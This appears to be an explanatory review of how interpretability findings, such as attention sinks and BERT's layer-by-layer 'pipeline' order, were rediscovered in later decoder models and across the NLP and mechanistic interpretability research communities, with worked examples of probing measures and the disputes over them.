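# Independent rediscovery of interpretability findings across language model generations and research communities

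## What counts as a rediscovery, and which communities are involved?

Interpretability research studies what information a neural network's internal numbers carry and which parts of the network produce which behaviour. Much of the work concerns language models. Researchers reported several of the field's better-known findings twice, first for BERT, which Google released in 2018, and some years later for larger text-generating models such as GPT and Llama. Some of the later papers cited the earlier work, while others presented the finding as new.

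One example is the finding that language models give much of their attention to tokens that matter little to the meaning of the text. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT and recorded its attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word draws on every other word. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator, a token that marks the end of a text and has no meaning of its own. An even spread would have given it about 1/64. They suggested that attending to the separator is a "no-op", which a component does when its usual function doesn't apply. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that Llama-2 puts a large share of its attention on the first few tokens of a text, even after they replaced those tokens with line breaks.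 They called such tokens "attention sinks". An appendix reports the same pattern in BERT, at the separator, but the paper does not cite the 2019 study.

A repeated finding may be a rediscovery, but the term covers cases ranging from honest replication to repeating earlier work without having read it. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of the models and of the people who study them.

### Inside a language model

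BERT, GPT and Llama are all transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises all of them. The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the revision as a sum:

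$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the output of the layer below, Attn and MLP are the two parts of the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the running total after the attention part adds its output. The formula omits some rescaling steps. Since each part only adds to the running total, researchers can ask what any one part contributed.

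The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads working side by side. The smaller "base" version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 in all. From each hidden state a head computes three further vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i^\top k_l)}$$

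and the head's output for token $i$ is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The denominator forces the weights to add up to one. A head therefore has no way of attending to nothing, and this is how Xiao and colleagues explain the sinks: attention without a useful target still has to land somewhere.

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) part works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, which usually produces a much longer vector. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. When researchers report a neuron that responds to negative reviews, for example, they often mean a coordinate in this middle step.

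BERT is an encoder model. Each token can draw on the text before and after it, and the model learns mainly by filling in blanked-out words. GPT-2 and Llama are decoder models. They learn by predicting the next token, and a causal mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. The two designs are similar enough that a model can be switched between them. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports training a small decoder model, Gemma-3, as an encoder. The researchers removed the causal mask, added a "blank" token to the vocabulary and blanked out 30 per cent of the text. When they put the causal mask back, all the weights carried over.

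So it would not be very surprising if encoders and decoders developed similar internal parts. But the mask still matters, because in a decoder every later token can attend to the first token, while few can attend to tokens near the end. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why Llama-2's attention sinks sit at the beginning of a text.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property off a model's hidden states. To find out whether layer 5 contains parts of speech, for example, they collect the layer-5 hidden states of many words, train the probe to label them as nouns, verbs and so on, and test it on words that were not in its training data. If the probe does well, the information is there, but the model may not use it, as *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) points out in its review of research on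 syntax. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing its activations and observing the effect. The review gives the example of a 2024 study of Gemma 2B by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who pushed the model's activations for Spanish sentences in the direction of the English ones and saw the predicted verb switch between singular and plural.

### Two research communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the fullest history of the people involved, but it is written by participants in that history. Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the perspective of natural language processing (NLP), and some of their own papers belong to the older literature that, in their view, newcomers have neglected. They still credit the newcomers with real advances, and they thank two of the most prominent, Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, for discussing the paper with them.

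By their account, NLP researchers were publishing close analyses of linguistic structure in neural models by 2016. Most of these concerned recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry a running state forward. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work such as Elman's 1991 analysis of the hidden states of a small recurrent network. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the subject, first met in 2018 and soon became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020.

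BERT arrived in the middle of this and topped the standard leaderboards, but nobody could fully explain why. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) gives that as its reason for looking inside the model. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) already mentions a "wave" of probing studies. The word "rediscovers" in its title refers to the model itself arriving at the steps of older language software. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT alone.

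Graichen and colleagues collected 337 articles on syntax in transformers up to July 2025. Encoders dominated the early years and decoders the later ones. Overall, 59 per cent of the articles looked only at encoder-style models, 28 per cent only at decoders, and 13 per cent compared the two. BERT alone accounts for 30 per cent of the results. Few papers carried a finding over from encoders to decoders, so anyone who wanted to know whether a BERT result held for Llama would often have had to run the experiment again. However, the count covers only syntax and excludes blog posts, where much of the other community's early work appeared.

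That other community began in computer vision. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in public in March 2020 in the Circuits thread, a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. The posts tried to explain image models through their weights, for example by identifying which neurons detect curves and how later neurons build on them. Olah wanted to distinguish this approach from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. Researchers were then losing trust in those methods. The contrast made sense within vision, which was the field most machine learning researchers had in mind. At ICML 2020, one of the main machine learning conferences, more than three times as many papers cited the leading vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

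In 2021 the Circuits work moved to language models. Several of the researchers had gone to Anthropic, and in December they began a new series there, the Transformer Circuits thread. They compared their task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In March 2022 they published a report on induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence.

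Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that what had been new in vision was not new in language, because NLP researchers were already using attention maps, probes, analyses of single neurons and causal interventions. In their view, the newcomers continued an existing field without engaging the people in it. Many newcomers came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know about this work. Reading lists in popular introductions often started in 2021 or 2022, after most of the BERT work.

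All this makes it easy to see how someone could miss an earlier paper. It does not show that any particular author did.

Later surveys give much the same account. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) adds the mechanistic side's reply that its detailed accounts of computation gave deeper insight into how models behave. Barez and colleagues describe lines of research, long treated as separate, that have increasingly converged under one name. These surveys may not be independent confirmation, because Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for the split, and Saphra co-authored the survey by Barez and colleagues.

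The word "mechanistic" is not much help in sorting the work. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four senses in circulation:

- narrow technical: research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- broad technical: any research that describes a network's internals
- narrow cultural: any research that comes out of the mechanistic interpretability community
- broad cultural: any interpretability research on AI, above all on language models

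Because "mechanistic" has several senses, a technique can count as mechanistic when the paper credited with it does not. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input to see whether the output changes. In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda counted it as mechanistic and credited it to that year's ROME paper, which used it to edit facts in language models, but counted ROME itself as not mechanistic. Two other groups, Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues, had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the community still shares no formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

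The narrow cultural sense is the most useful for finding out who knew what, because it picks out people. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by its lead authors. It is mechanistic if they came to the field through the mechanistic community or the AI alignment community around it, and NLP if they have close ties to interpretability research at the ACL. This rule is workable, but some papers fit neither group. Xiao and colleagues, for example, were doing efficiency engineering. They wanted chatbots to keep up very long conversations without running out of memory. Their paper's missing reference to Clark and colleagues therefore cannot be explained simply by mechanistic researchers not reading the ACL's proceedings.

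### Five meanings of "rediscovery"

People apply the word to at least five things, and not all of them are faults.

A replication repeats an earlier finding and cites it. Clark and colleagues found that no single attention head in BERT could recover the grammatical structure of sentences. The best head found 34.5 per cent of the links between words, against 26.3 per cent for a rule that always picks the next word. They note that Raganato and Tiedemann had reported something similar in 2018. This sort of repetition is uncontroversial, and interpretability could probably use more of it.

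An extension takes a known finding to a new kind of model. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), for example, reports linguistic patterns in the vectors of BERT and of the decoder models Gemma, Qwen and Llama, and explicitly aligns its results with earlier layer-by-layer studies of BERT. The patterns appeared in the decoders only with an extra technique, and the paper tests practical consequences only in BERT, so even a declared extension may carry over only part of a result.

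Near-simultaneous discovery occurs when groups reach the same result too close together for one to have built on the other. In 2019, separate groups connected attention with syntax, some by correlation and one by intervention. Xiao and colleagues likewise treat a 2023 paper by Darcet and colleagues as parallel work. That paper found similar spikes of attention in image models.

Renaming means giving an existing idea a new name. Vig and colleagues described their 2020 experiments as "causal mediation analysis", the ROME paper called its version "causal tracing", and Nanda's guide uses "activation patching". The procedures differ in detail, and a new name sometimes marks a real difference, so one has to compare the definitions. Renaming also makes earlier work harder to find, because a search for the new term will not turn up the old papers.

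The fifth kind is reinvention in ignorance, in which later authors reach a result that is already public, do not know of it, and present it as new. Several NLP researchers have publicly made this charge against work from the mechanistic community. It is also the hardest of the five to establish, because it depends on what the later authors knew.

Dates and content both help distinguish these cases. The relevant date is the day a result became public, which for a preprint or a forum post may be long before any conference. Simultaneous discovery is possible if two papers appeared four months apart, but not if they appeared four years apart. Comparing content means checking what each group measured, in which model, and whether they intervened or only observed, because two papers can fit the same one-line summary when one offers a conjecture and the other tests it.

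The citation record is the other main source of evidence. A later paper may discuss the earlier finding, cite it in passing or omit it. These labels describe pairs of papers, so all three can apply to a single later paper. For example, Xiao and colleagues discuss the work on image models at some length, give one sentence to a similar observation from research on quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision), and omit Clark and colleagues.

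A missing citation is weak evidence that authors did not know about a paper. They may have read it and left it out because they thought it marginal, cited a survey that covers the point, considered the finding common knowledge, or forgot. They may also have heard of the result in conversation without seeing the paper. Even a citation does not prove that they read more than the abstract. In the case of attention sinks, ignorance does seem the most likely explanation, because the appendix presents the result on BERT's separator as the authors' own finding, and citing the 2019 paper would have helped their argument that sinks occur in transformers generally. But this is a guess about motives, and a statement from the authors would be much better evidence, as would a revised version that adds the reference after someone pointed it out.

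### Why findings might repeat

Perhaps the later researchers missed the earlier papers. If that explains most of the cases, later papers should omit earlier work most often when it came from another community, and they should repeat mistakes that others had already corrected. Saphra and Wiegreffe believe something like this has happened. They say the newer community has been revisiting old debates, such as whether a correlation between an activation and a concept shows anything about causation.

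Alternatively, the mechanisms may really recur. Transformers trained on text might develop the same internal parts whatever their size and whichever direction they process text in, so anyone who looked would find them, whether or not they knew the earlier work. Taking the same measurement in both kinds of model would test this. Xiao and colleagues ran a small test of this sort in their BERT appendix, and the result supported recurrence.

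The methods may also have changed. Researchers with better tools may have established something stronger than their predecessors did, so that the two findings sound alike only in summary. The later paper should then contain evidence that the older technique could not have produced, typically an intervention where the earlier work had a correlation. Interventions remain uncommon (19 per cent of studies in Graichen and colleagues' sample used them), which is one reason not to assume this in advance.

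These explanations do not exclude one another. Attention sinks may well be an example of both a missed citation and a mechanism that recurs.

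## Does the layer order found in BERT hold in large decoder models?

One of the best-known claims about BERT is that its layers process parts of speech first, then grammar, then meaning, in the same order as older language software. Several recent papers have looked for this order in decoder models. They cite the original study, so they knew about the earlier work, whereas attention sinks were probably rediscovered unknowingly. However, other researchers had already disputed the result for BERT itself.

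### Assigning a task to a layer

Before neural networks became standard, programs for analysing text often ran as a pipeline. One component labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on. The next worked out the grammatical structure, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick asked whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence.

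The layer order in BERT was found with edge probing. A separate probe was trained for each of eight tasks while BERT's weights stayed fixed. Each probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label. In "Maria dropped the cup because she tripped", the coreference probe might receive the vectors for "Maria" and "she" and predict whether they refer to the same person.

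They took two measurements. In the first, the probe reads a weighted mix of all the layers:

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and layer 0 is the input vector, which contains no context. The weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ add up to one, and $\gamma_\tau$ rescales the weighted sum. The probe learns separate weights for each task $\tau$, so a large weight suggests that the layer was useful for that task. The task's "centre of gravity" is the average layer number, weighted by $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$.

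For the second measurement they trained a series of probes. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up the stack. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement in score when the probe gets access to it:

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}_\tau^{(\ell)} - \mathrm{Score}_\tau^{(\ell-1)}$$

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

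An invented model with four layers shows how this works. Suppose that its probes score as follows:

| Task (invented scores) | Layer 0 only | Up to layer 1 | Up to layer 2 | Up to layer 3 | Up to layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 80 | 92 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| Coreference | 60 | 62 | 66 | 74 | 80 |

For parts of speech, the gains at layers 1 to 4 are 12, 3, 1 and 0, which add up to 16. The expected layer is (1×12 + 2×3 + 3×1 + 4×0) / 16, or about 1.3. For coreference, the gains are 2, 4, 8 and 6, so the expected layer is later, at (2 + 8 + 24 + 24) / 20 = 2.9. A third task that gained five points at every layer would have an expected layer of 2.5, even though its gains are not concentrated at any layer.

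In the 24-layer version of BERT, Tenney and colleagues found part-of-speech information earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. They did not consider the order rigid, because in individual sentences an early interpretation often changed once higher layers supplied context that resolved an ambiguity.

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion at the same conference with a simpler method. They trained a separate probe on each layer of the 12-layer BERT, using the vector of a special token at the start of the text as a summary of the sentence. They used ten tasks in three groups: surface tasks, such as predicting the length of a sentence; syntactic tasks, which concern its structure; and semantic tasks, such as identifying tense or detecting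 whether someone has replaced a word with an unsuitable one. They summarized the result as surface information in the bottom layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top.

Peters and colleagues had already reported a similar order in 2018. They found that several kinds of language model, including recurrent networks, represent word forms in the lowest layers, local grammar above them and longer-range meaning near the top. Jawahar and colleagues cite this work and present their own finding as showing that the hierarchy also exists in BERT, which has a different training objective, so the BERT result was an extension as the previous section defines it.

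### What a probe's score can hide

A high score may have little to do with what the model learned in training. Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that encoders with random weights carried a surprising amount of information about words and structure. Jawahar and colleagues therefore repeated every test on an untrained BERT, with all its weights set at random. The table gives each task's best layer in the trained model and the untrained model's accuracy at that layer, calculated from the differences they published.

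| Task | Group | Best layer | Trained (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2 | 92.3 |
| Which word occurs | surface | 4 | 69.8 | 0.2 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 28.3 |
| Top-level phrases | syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 44.6 |
| Two words swapped | syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 49.9 |
| Tense | semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 66.2 |
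| Number of the object | semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 61.1 |
| Unsuitable word | semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| Clauses swapped | semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 49.8 |

The random model does very well on sentence length, scoring 90.9 per cent at layer 12 compared with 69.5 per cent for the trained model. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still recover some properties. On other tasks, such as detecting swapped words, the random model does no better than chance, so almost all of the trained model's success there must come from training.

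The layer where a task seems to belong also depends on the baseline. If we choose the layer with the largest advantage over the untrained model, instead of the highest accuracy, the grammatical number of the subject moves from layer 6 to layer 9, and that of the object moves from layer 7 to layer 1.

A second problem is that the probe may learn the task by itself. It is trained on thousands of labelled words and could memorize that "table" is a noun. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task to check for this. The experimenter gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label, so "table" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. Since the labels have no linguistic content, a probe can do well only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

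Suppose, again with invented figures, that a large probe labels 97 per cent of words with the right part of speech and 92 per cent with the right arbitrary label, so its selectivity is 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 95 and 70 per cent has a selectivity of 25 points. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate, but its score is much better evidence about the model because it had less capacity to memorize. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), a study of how linguistic information develops during training, argues that the field needs such controls, along with interventions, because probes appear to succeed on random models.

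Neither check was designed to test whether one kind of processing comes before another. A probe can be selective and perform far better on a trained model than on a random one, but still mislead about the order.

### The dispute over BERT

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the expected-layer measurements on seven tasks and confirmed the numbers, but disagreed about the explanation. Some tasks require information from words that are far apart, while others require only two or three neighbouring words. They suggested that BERT may need more layers to connect distant words, whatever the task, and that the tasks people call semantic happen to involve longer distances.

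To test this, they sorted the examples by context length, the number of tokens that the probe's target spans. Finding grammatical links between words had a lower expected layer than recognising names at every range of lengths. But the order reversed when they compared only long examples of the first task (nine tokens or more) with short examples of the second (three to five). By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

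Jawahar and colleagues have some data that fit this explanation. They tested whether each layer carries enough information to choose between a singular and a plural verb, a choice that follows the same grammatical rule however many distracting nouns separate the subject from the verb. With no distracting nouns, accuracy was already 95.0 per cent at layer 5 and hardly rose after that. With four, where the subject stood about 13 words from the verb on average, accuracy was 36.1 per cent at layer 5 and peaked at 48.9 per cent at layer 9.

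Niu, Lu and Penn made the most direct challenge in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). They began with the published results of the two 2019 studies and ran the statistical tests that both had left out.

Niu and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks by best layer with the order surface, syntactic, semantic. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The agreement was moderate (τ = 0.596), but it fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks, because all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peak between layers 6 and 9 (see the table above). The peaks are also very flat. Accuracy on tense varies by only 0.3 percentage points from layer 6 to layer 11, so the "best" layer means little. It is also debatable whether tense and grammatical number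 are semantic. A reviewer raised this, and Niu and colleagues agreed that both are arguably matters of grammar.

Tenney and colleagues' results initially seemed to hold up better. The centre of gravity correlated only weakly with the pipeline order (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), but the expected layer correlated very strongly (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005). Niu and colleagues objected that the expected layer does not measure depth. The largest gain came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. The tasks differ in how the remaining gains are spread over the rest of the network. In a 24-layer model, a task with perfectly even gains has an expected layer of 12.5, while a task whose gains cluster in the early layers has a much lower one. A task can therefore look "later" merely because its gains are more even, and evenness correlated with the pipeline order almost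 as well as the expected layer did.

They concluded that the pipeline claim was "at best, inconclusive". They thought the same data would also fit a model in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers.

This is a good argument against reading the expected layer as the place where BERT performs a task, but a less convincing one that the order is an illusion, given the correlation of 0.933. Niu and colleagues also call averaging layer numbers a statistical fallacy, on the grounds that the numbers are only ranks. That seems too strong, because each layer is one more step of computation, and treating the steps as equally spaced is at least a reasonable approximation.

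They then built a new probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each layer and each word, separately for every sentence. Training it from 20 random starting points for 30 rounds produced 600 results per task. Agreement with the pipeline order was again moderate (τ = 0.503) and almost disappeared without the surface tasks (τ = 0.134). The layer given the most weight varied between sentences and between random starts, but the word given the most weight was much more stable. For tense, for example, it was the verb or its ending.

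The results differed for one task, estimating the depth of a sentence's syntax tree. The probe used prepositions at around layer 3 on average and nouns at around layer 7. Both are parts of speech and belong to the same step of the classical pipeline, so the pipeline does not predict this difference.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, looked for the layer that adds the most to the one just before it, because the layer with the highest accuracy may only be passing on information that earlier layers computed. They tested BERT models for seven languages. When the task was to find the word on which another word depends grammatically, accuracy peaked around layer 6 on average, but the largest gain came around layer 2.

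Kunz and Kuhlmann also compared words used in their most frequent part of speech with words used in a rarer one, such as "run" as a noun. The rarer uses peaked later when measured by accuracy (layer 6.1 against 3.6), as one would expect of a harder task, but came earlier when measured by gain (layer 1.3 against 2.3). Because the patterns differed between the seven models, Kunz and Kuhlmann doubted how general such orderings are.

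*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), by contrast, found roughly the original order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, although a closer look at parts of speech again showed a more complicated pattern. *Derivational Probing* (2025) still uses the expected layer, applying it to the parts of a sentence's grammatical structure in BERT.

The evidence for BERT's layer order is mixed. Nobody seems to dispute that surface information sits in lower layers than the rest. The order of the other tasks depends on the measure, and where that order appears, the distance between words may explain it just as well as a split between layers that handle grammar and layers that handle meaning.

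### The evidence from decoder models

The broadest comparison of older and newer models is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which covers 25 models. Three are encoders, including two versions of BERT, and 21 are decoders, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The other model, mT5, combines an encoder with a decoder. The training data ranged from 200 million to 18 trillion tokens.

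At every layer they trained a linear probe and a small neural network with 64 hidden units to predict each word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for both "walk" and "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. For inflection they also trained a random forest. The words came from annotated texts in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. If the network does much better than the linear probe, the information is present but takes some further computation to extract.

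The two properties behaved quite differently:

| | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma, linear probe | 0.8 to 1.0 in most models | lower throughout; 0.3 in the encoder DeBERTa |
| Lemma, Turkish | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Inflection, linear probe | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 |

The small network lost less accuracy on lemmas in the later layers than the linear probe did, so some of the information was still there in a form the linear probe couldn't read. For inflection, the small network was barely more accurate, because the linear probe already worked nearly everywhere. The pattern appeared in encoders and decoders, in small and large models, and before and after instruction training.

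Li and Subramani also ran Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Selectivity was high for inflection and low for lemmas, and they concluded that models memorize word identity but learn general patterns for inflection. The conclusion about word identity doesn't quite follow, because a control task measures how much the probe can memorize. Predicting lemmas is close to a lookup, since the probe must map thousands of word forms to thousands of labels, much as it does in the control task. We would therefore expect low selectivity for lemmas however the model stores words.

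They also added steering vectors to the hidden states to push them from one inflection towards another, which usually changed the probe's prediction. This worked less well in some layers of the Qwen2.5 models, where one or two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation between hidden states. They measured the effect on the probe but not on the text the model then wrote, so the experiment can't show that the model uses the information about inflection.

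The study's implications for the pipeline differ between versions. The October 2025 version, titled *Echoes of BERT*, covers eight tasks. In it, Li and Subramani report that the classical pipeline persists in modern models, naming BERT, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 as examples. They find parts of speech and grammatical links in the early layers, names and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and other relations later on.

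Li and Subramani (2026) make a narrower claim in the ACL 2026 proceedings version of *Model Internal Sleuthing*. The abstract covers only lexical identity and inflection, and makes no claim about semantic roles, coreference or a pipeline. They report that a linear probe can read inflection throughout the model, while lexical identity is prominent early and weakens with depth. They suggest that transformers trade some information about the exact word for compact representations that help with prediction.

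The difference matters for citing the work, because only the October version answers the question Tenney and colleagues asked. The ACL abstract supports a regularity shared by old and new models, but this is barely relevant to whether grammar comes before meaning, since neither of the two properties in the abstract concerns sentence meaning. The finding on inflection also doesn't fit neatly into a pipeline, because a property that is equally easy to read at every layer can't be assigned to a stage. It might still arise early and persist, and in English the ending of "walked" marks the tense before the first layer processes the word.

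*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines the geometry of the hidden states and describes its result as a partial confirmation of the pipeline. Using only linear methods, it finds that syntactic and semantic information can be partly separated. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* found its patterns without a probe, so the concern about memorization does not apply. It also reports an intervention in BERT, in which the early-layer structures it calls magnets influenced a syntactic task more than a semantic one, while late-layer magnets influenced the semantic task more. The 2019 studies lacked this kind of evidence, but the intervention covers only BERT and one task of each kind, in English.

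Research on decoders has also produced a description of the layers that owes little to linguistics. Lad and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers from decoder models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models still kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, without any retraining. From this and further experiments they proposed four stages:

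- detokenization, in which the model combines pieces of words and their immediate context
- feature engineering, in which it builds up information about entities and the task
- prediction ensembling, in which candidates for the next token emerge
- residual sharpening, in which the last layers remove what no longer helps the prediction

The first two stages somewhat resemble the BERT account, in which local information comes before more abstract information. The last two concern the choice of the next token and have no counterpart among the probing tasks, so it would be a stretch to call this a replication of the BERT result. If anything, the swaps are some evidence against a strict pipeline, in which each step needs the finished output of the previous one.

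### What a repetition can establish

The later papers cite the original finding, unlike what one might expect of a rediscovery, but the criticism of it is harder to find in them. The 2025 text of *Model Internal Sleuthing* cites both 2019 studies as evidence that layers specialise, but its reference list does not include Slobodkin and colleagues, Niu and colleagues, or Kunz and Kuhlmann. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* does cite Niu and colleagues, but only in a list of probing studies, directly before describing the pipeline as the "emergent consensus". Nothing in that passage indicates that one of the listed papers had argued against the pipeline. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* does describe the earlier results as contested.

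The omission matters in practice because repeating a method also repeats its weaknesses. Suppose someone runs the same tasks on Llama and finds the same order. Coreference examples nearly always span more words than part-of-speech examples, so coreference will appear later in any model that needs several layers to connect distant words, whether or not the model has separate stages for grammar and meaning.

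Such a result would still be useful because it would show that the measurement doesn't depend on BERT's fill-in-the-blank training or small size, which is some evidence for a common cause in encoders and decoders. It wouldn't identify that cause, because the two explanations predict the same numbers, and testing twenty-five models instead of one doesn't change that.

The causal mask also makes the comparison harder. In "The old man the boats", a reader needs the end of the sentence to see that "man" is a verb. BERT can use those later words when it builds its vector for "man", but a decoder can't. A low score for the decoder at that token might be caused by the mask, in which case it isn't evidence about which layer handles parts of speech. Li and Subramani used the vector of each word's last token in their decoders and acknowledge that this may not be the best choice for every architecture.

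A repetition would be more informative if it compared tasks at equal context lengths, as Slobodkin and colleagues recommended in 2021. If semantic tasks still appeared in later layers in Llama or Qwen, the distance between words could no longer explain the order. Researchers could then test whether the model depends on that order by intervening on the decoder's layers and measuring the effect on the text it produces.

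## Were attention sinks already known from BERT?

Attention sinks were largely known already. In June 2019, two groups of NLP researchers, one studying BERT and the other GPT-2, reported that attention concentrates on a token with little content. Both suggested that heads do this when their usual function doesn't apply. The 2023 work on Llama-2 gave the pattern its current name and showed that removing the token can severely degrade a model's predictions, which the earlier work had not shown.

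### The separator in BERT

More than 90 per cent of the attention from BERT's separator goes to itself or to the other separator in the input. This counts against one of the two explanations that Clark and colleagues considered for the attention the separator receives. If the separator collected a summary of the passage for other heads to use, as that explanation proposes, it should attend to the whole passage.

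They therefore preferred the "no-op" explanation. In one layer 8 head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs. Words other than nouns, which have no such verb, mostly attend to the separator.

They tested this with gradients. For each attention weight, they calculated how much a small change in it would affect BERT's error in guessing blanked-out words. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention became very small, so attending slightly more or less to the separator makes almost no difference to the output. This is good evidence for a no-op, but gradients only describe small changes and can't predict what happens if the separator is removed.

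It was also unclear how a token could receive so much attention and contribute so little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the answer in the other half of the calculation. They wrote a head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head makes from token $j$'s hidden state. What a token contributes depends on the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, so a large weight on a short vector may add very little. Suppose the separator has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5, while a noun has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5. The separator contributes 0.3 and the noun 0.5, although the noun gets a sixth of the attention.

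Real separators behave much like this invented one. In 992 of Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's attention weight and the length of its vector. The correlation was −0.34 for the token that opens each text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Common words also tended to have short vectors, but attention weights showed no clear relation to word frequency.

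Kobayashi and colleagues presented their finding that BERT takes little from its special tokens as contrary to previous studies. That seems a bit strong, because Clark and colleagues had already suspected that the separator contributed nothing, and Kobayashi and colleagues say their result supports this no-op explanation. The finding does contradict anyone who reads attention weights as a measure of importance.

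### The first token in GPT-2

The closest precedent for the Llama-2 finding is in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, a paper about grammar by Vig and Belinkov (2019). They ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences through the smallest version of GPT-2 and found that, on average, 57 per cent of the attention went to the first token of the sentence. In some heads the figure was over 97 per cent.

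Some of this follows from the causal mask. If every token in a 28-token sentence (about the average in their sample) spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token would receive about 14 per cent, a quarter of the observed figure.

Vig and Belinkov thought that tokens attend to the first token by default when nothing else is relevant. They called this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis because they were studying which heads follow grammatical links, and attention to the first token doesn't show that. They describe it in one paragraph under a heading about filtering and don't mention it in the abstract, so someone looking for work on attention in decoders could easily miss it.

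By mid-2019, a published report had described a decoder that attends mostly to its first token and had given the explanation that researchers still give. But the authors regarded this pattern as a nuisance and did not test what the model would do without it.

### A caching failure

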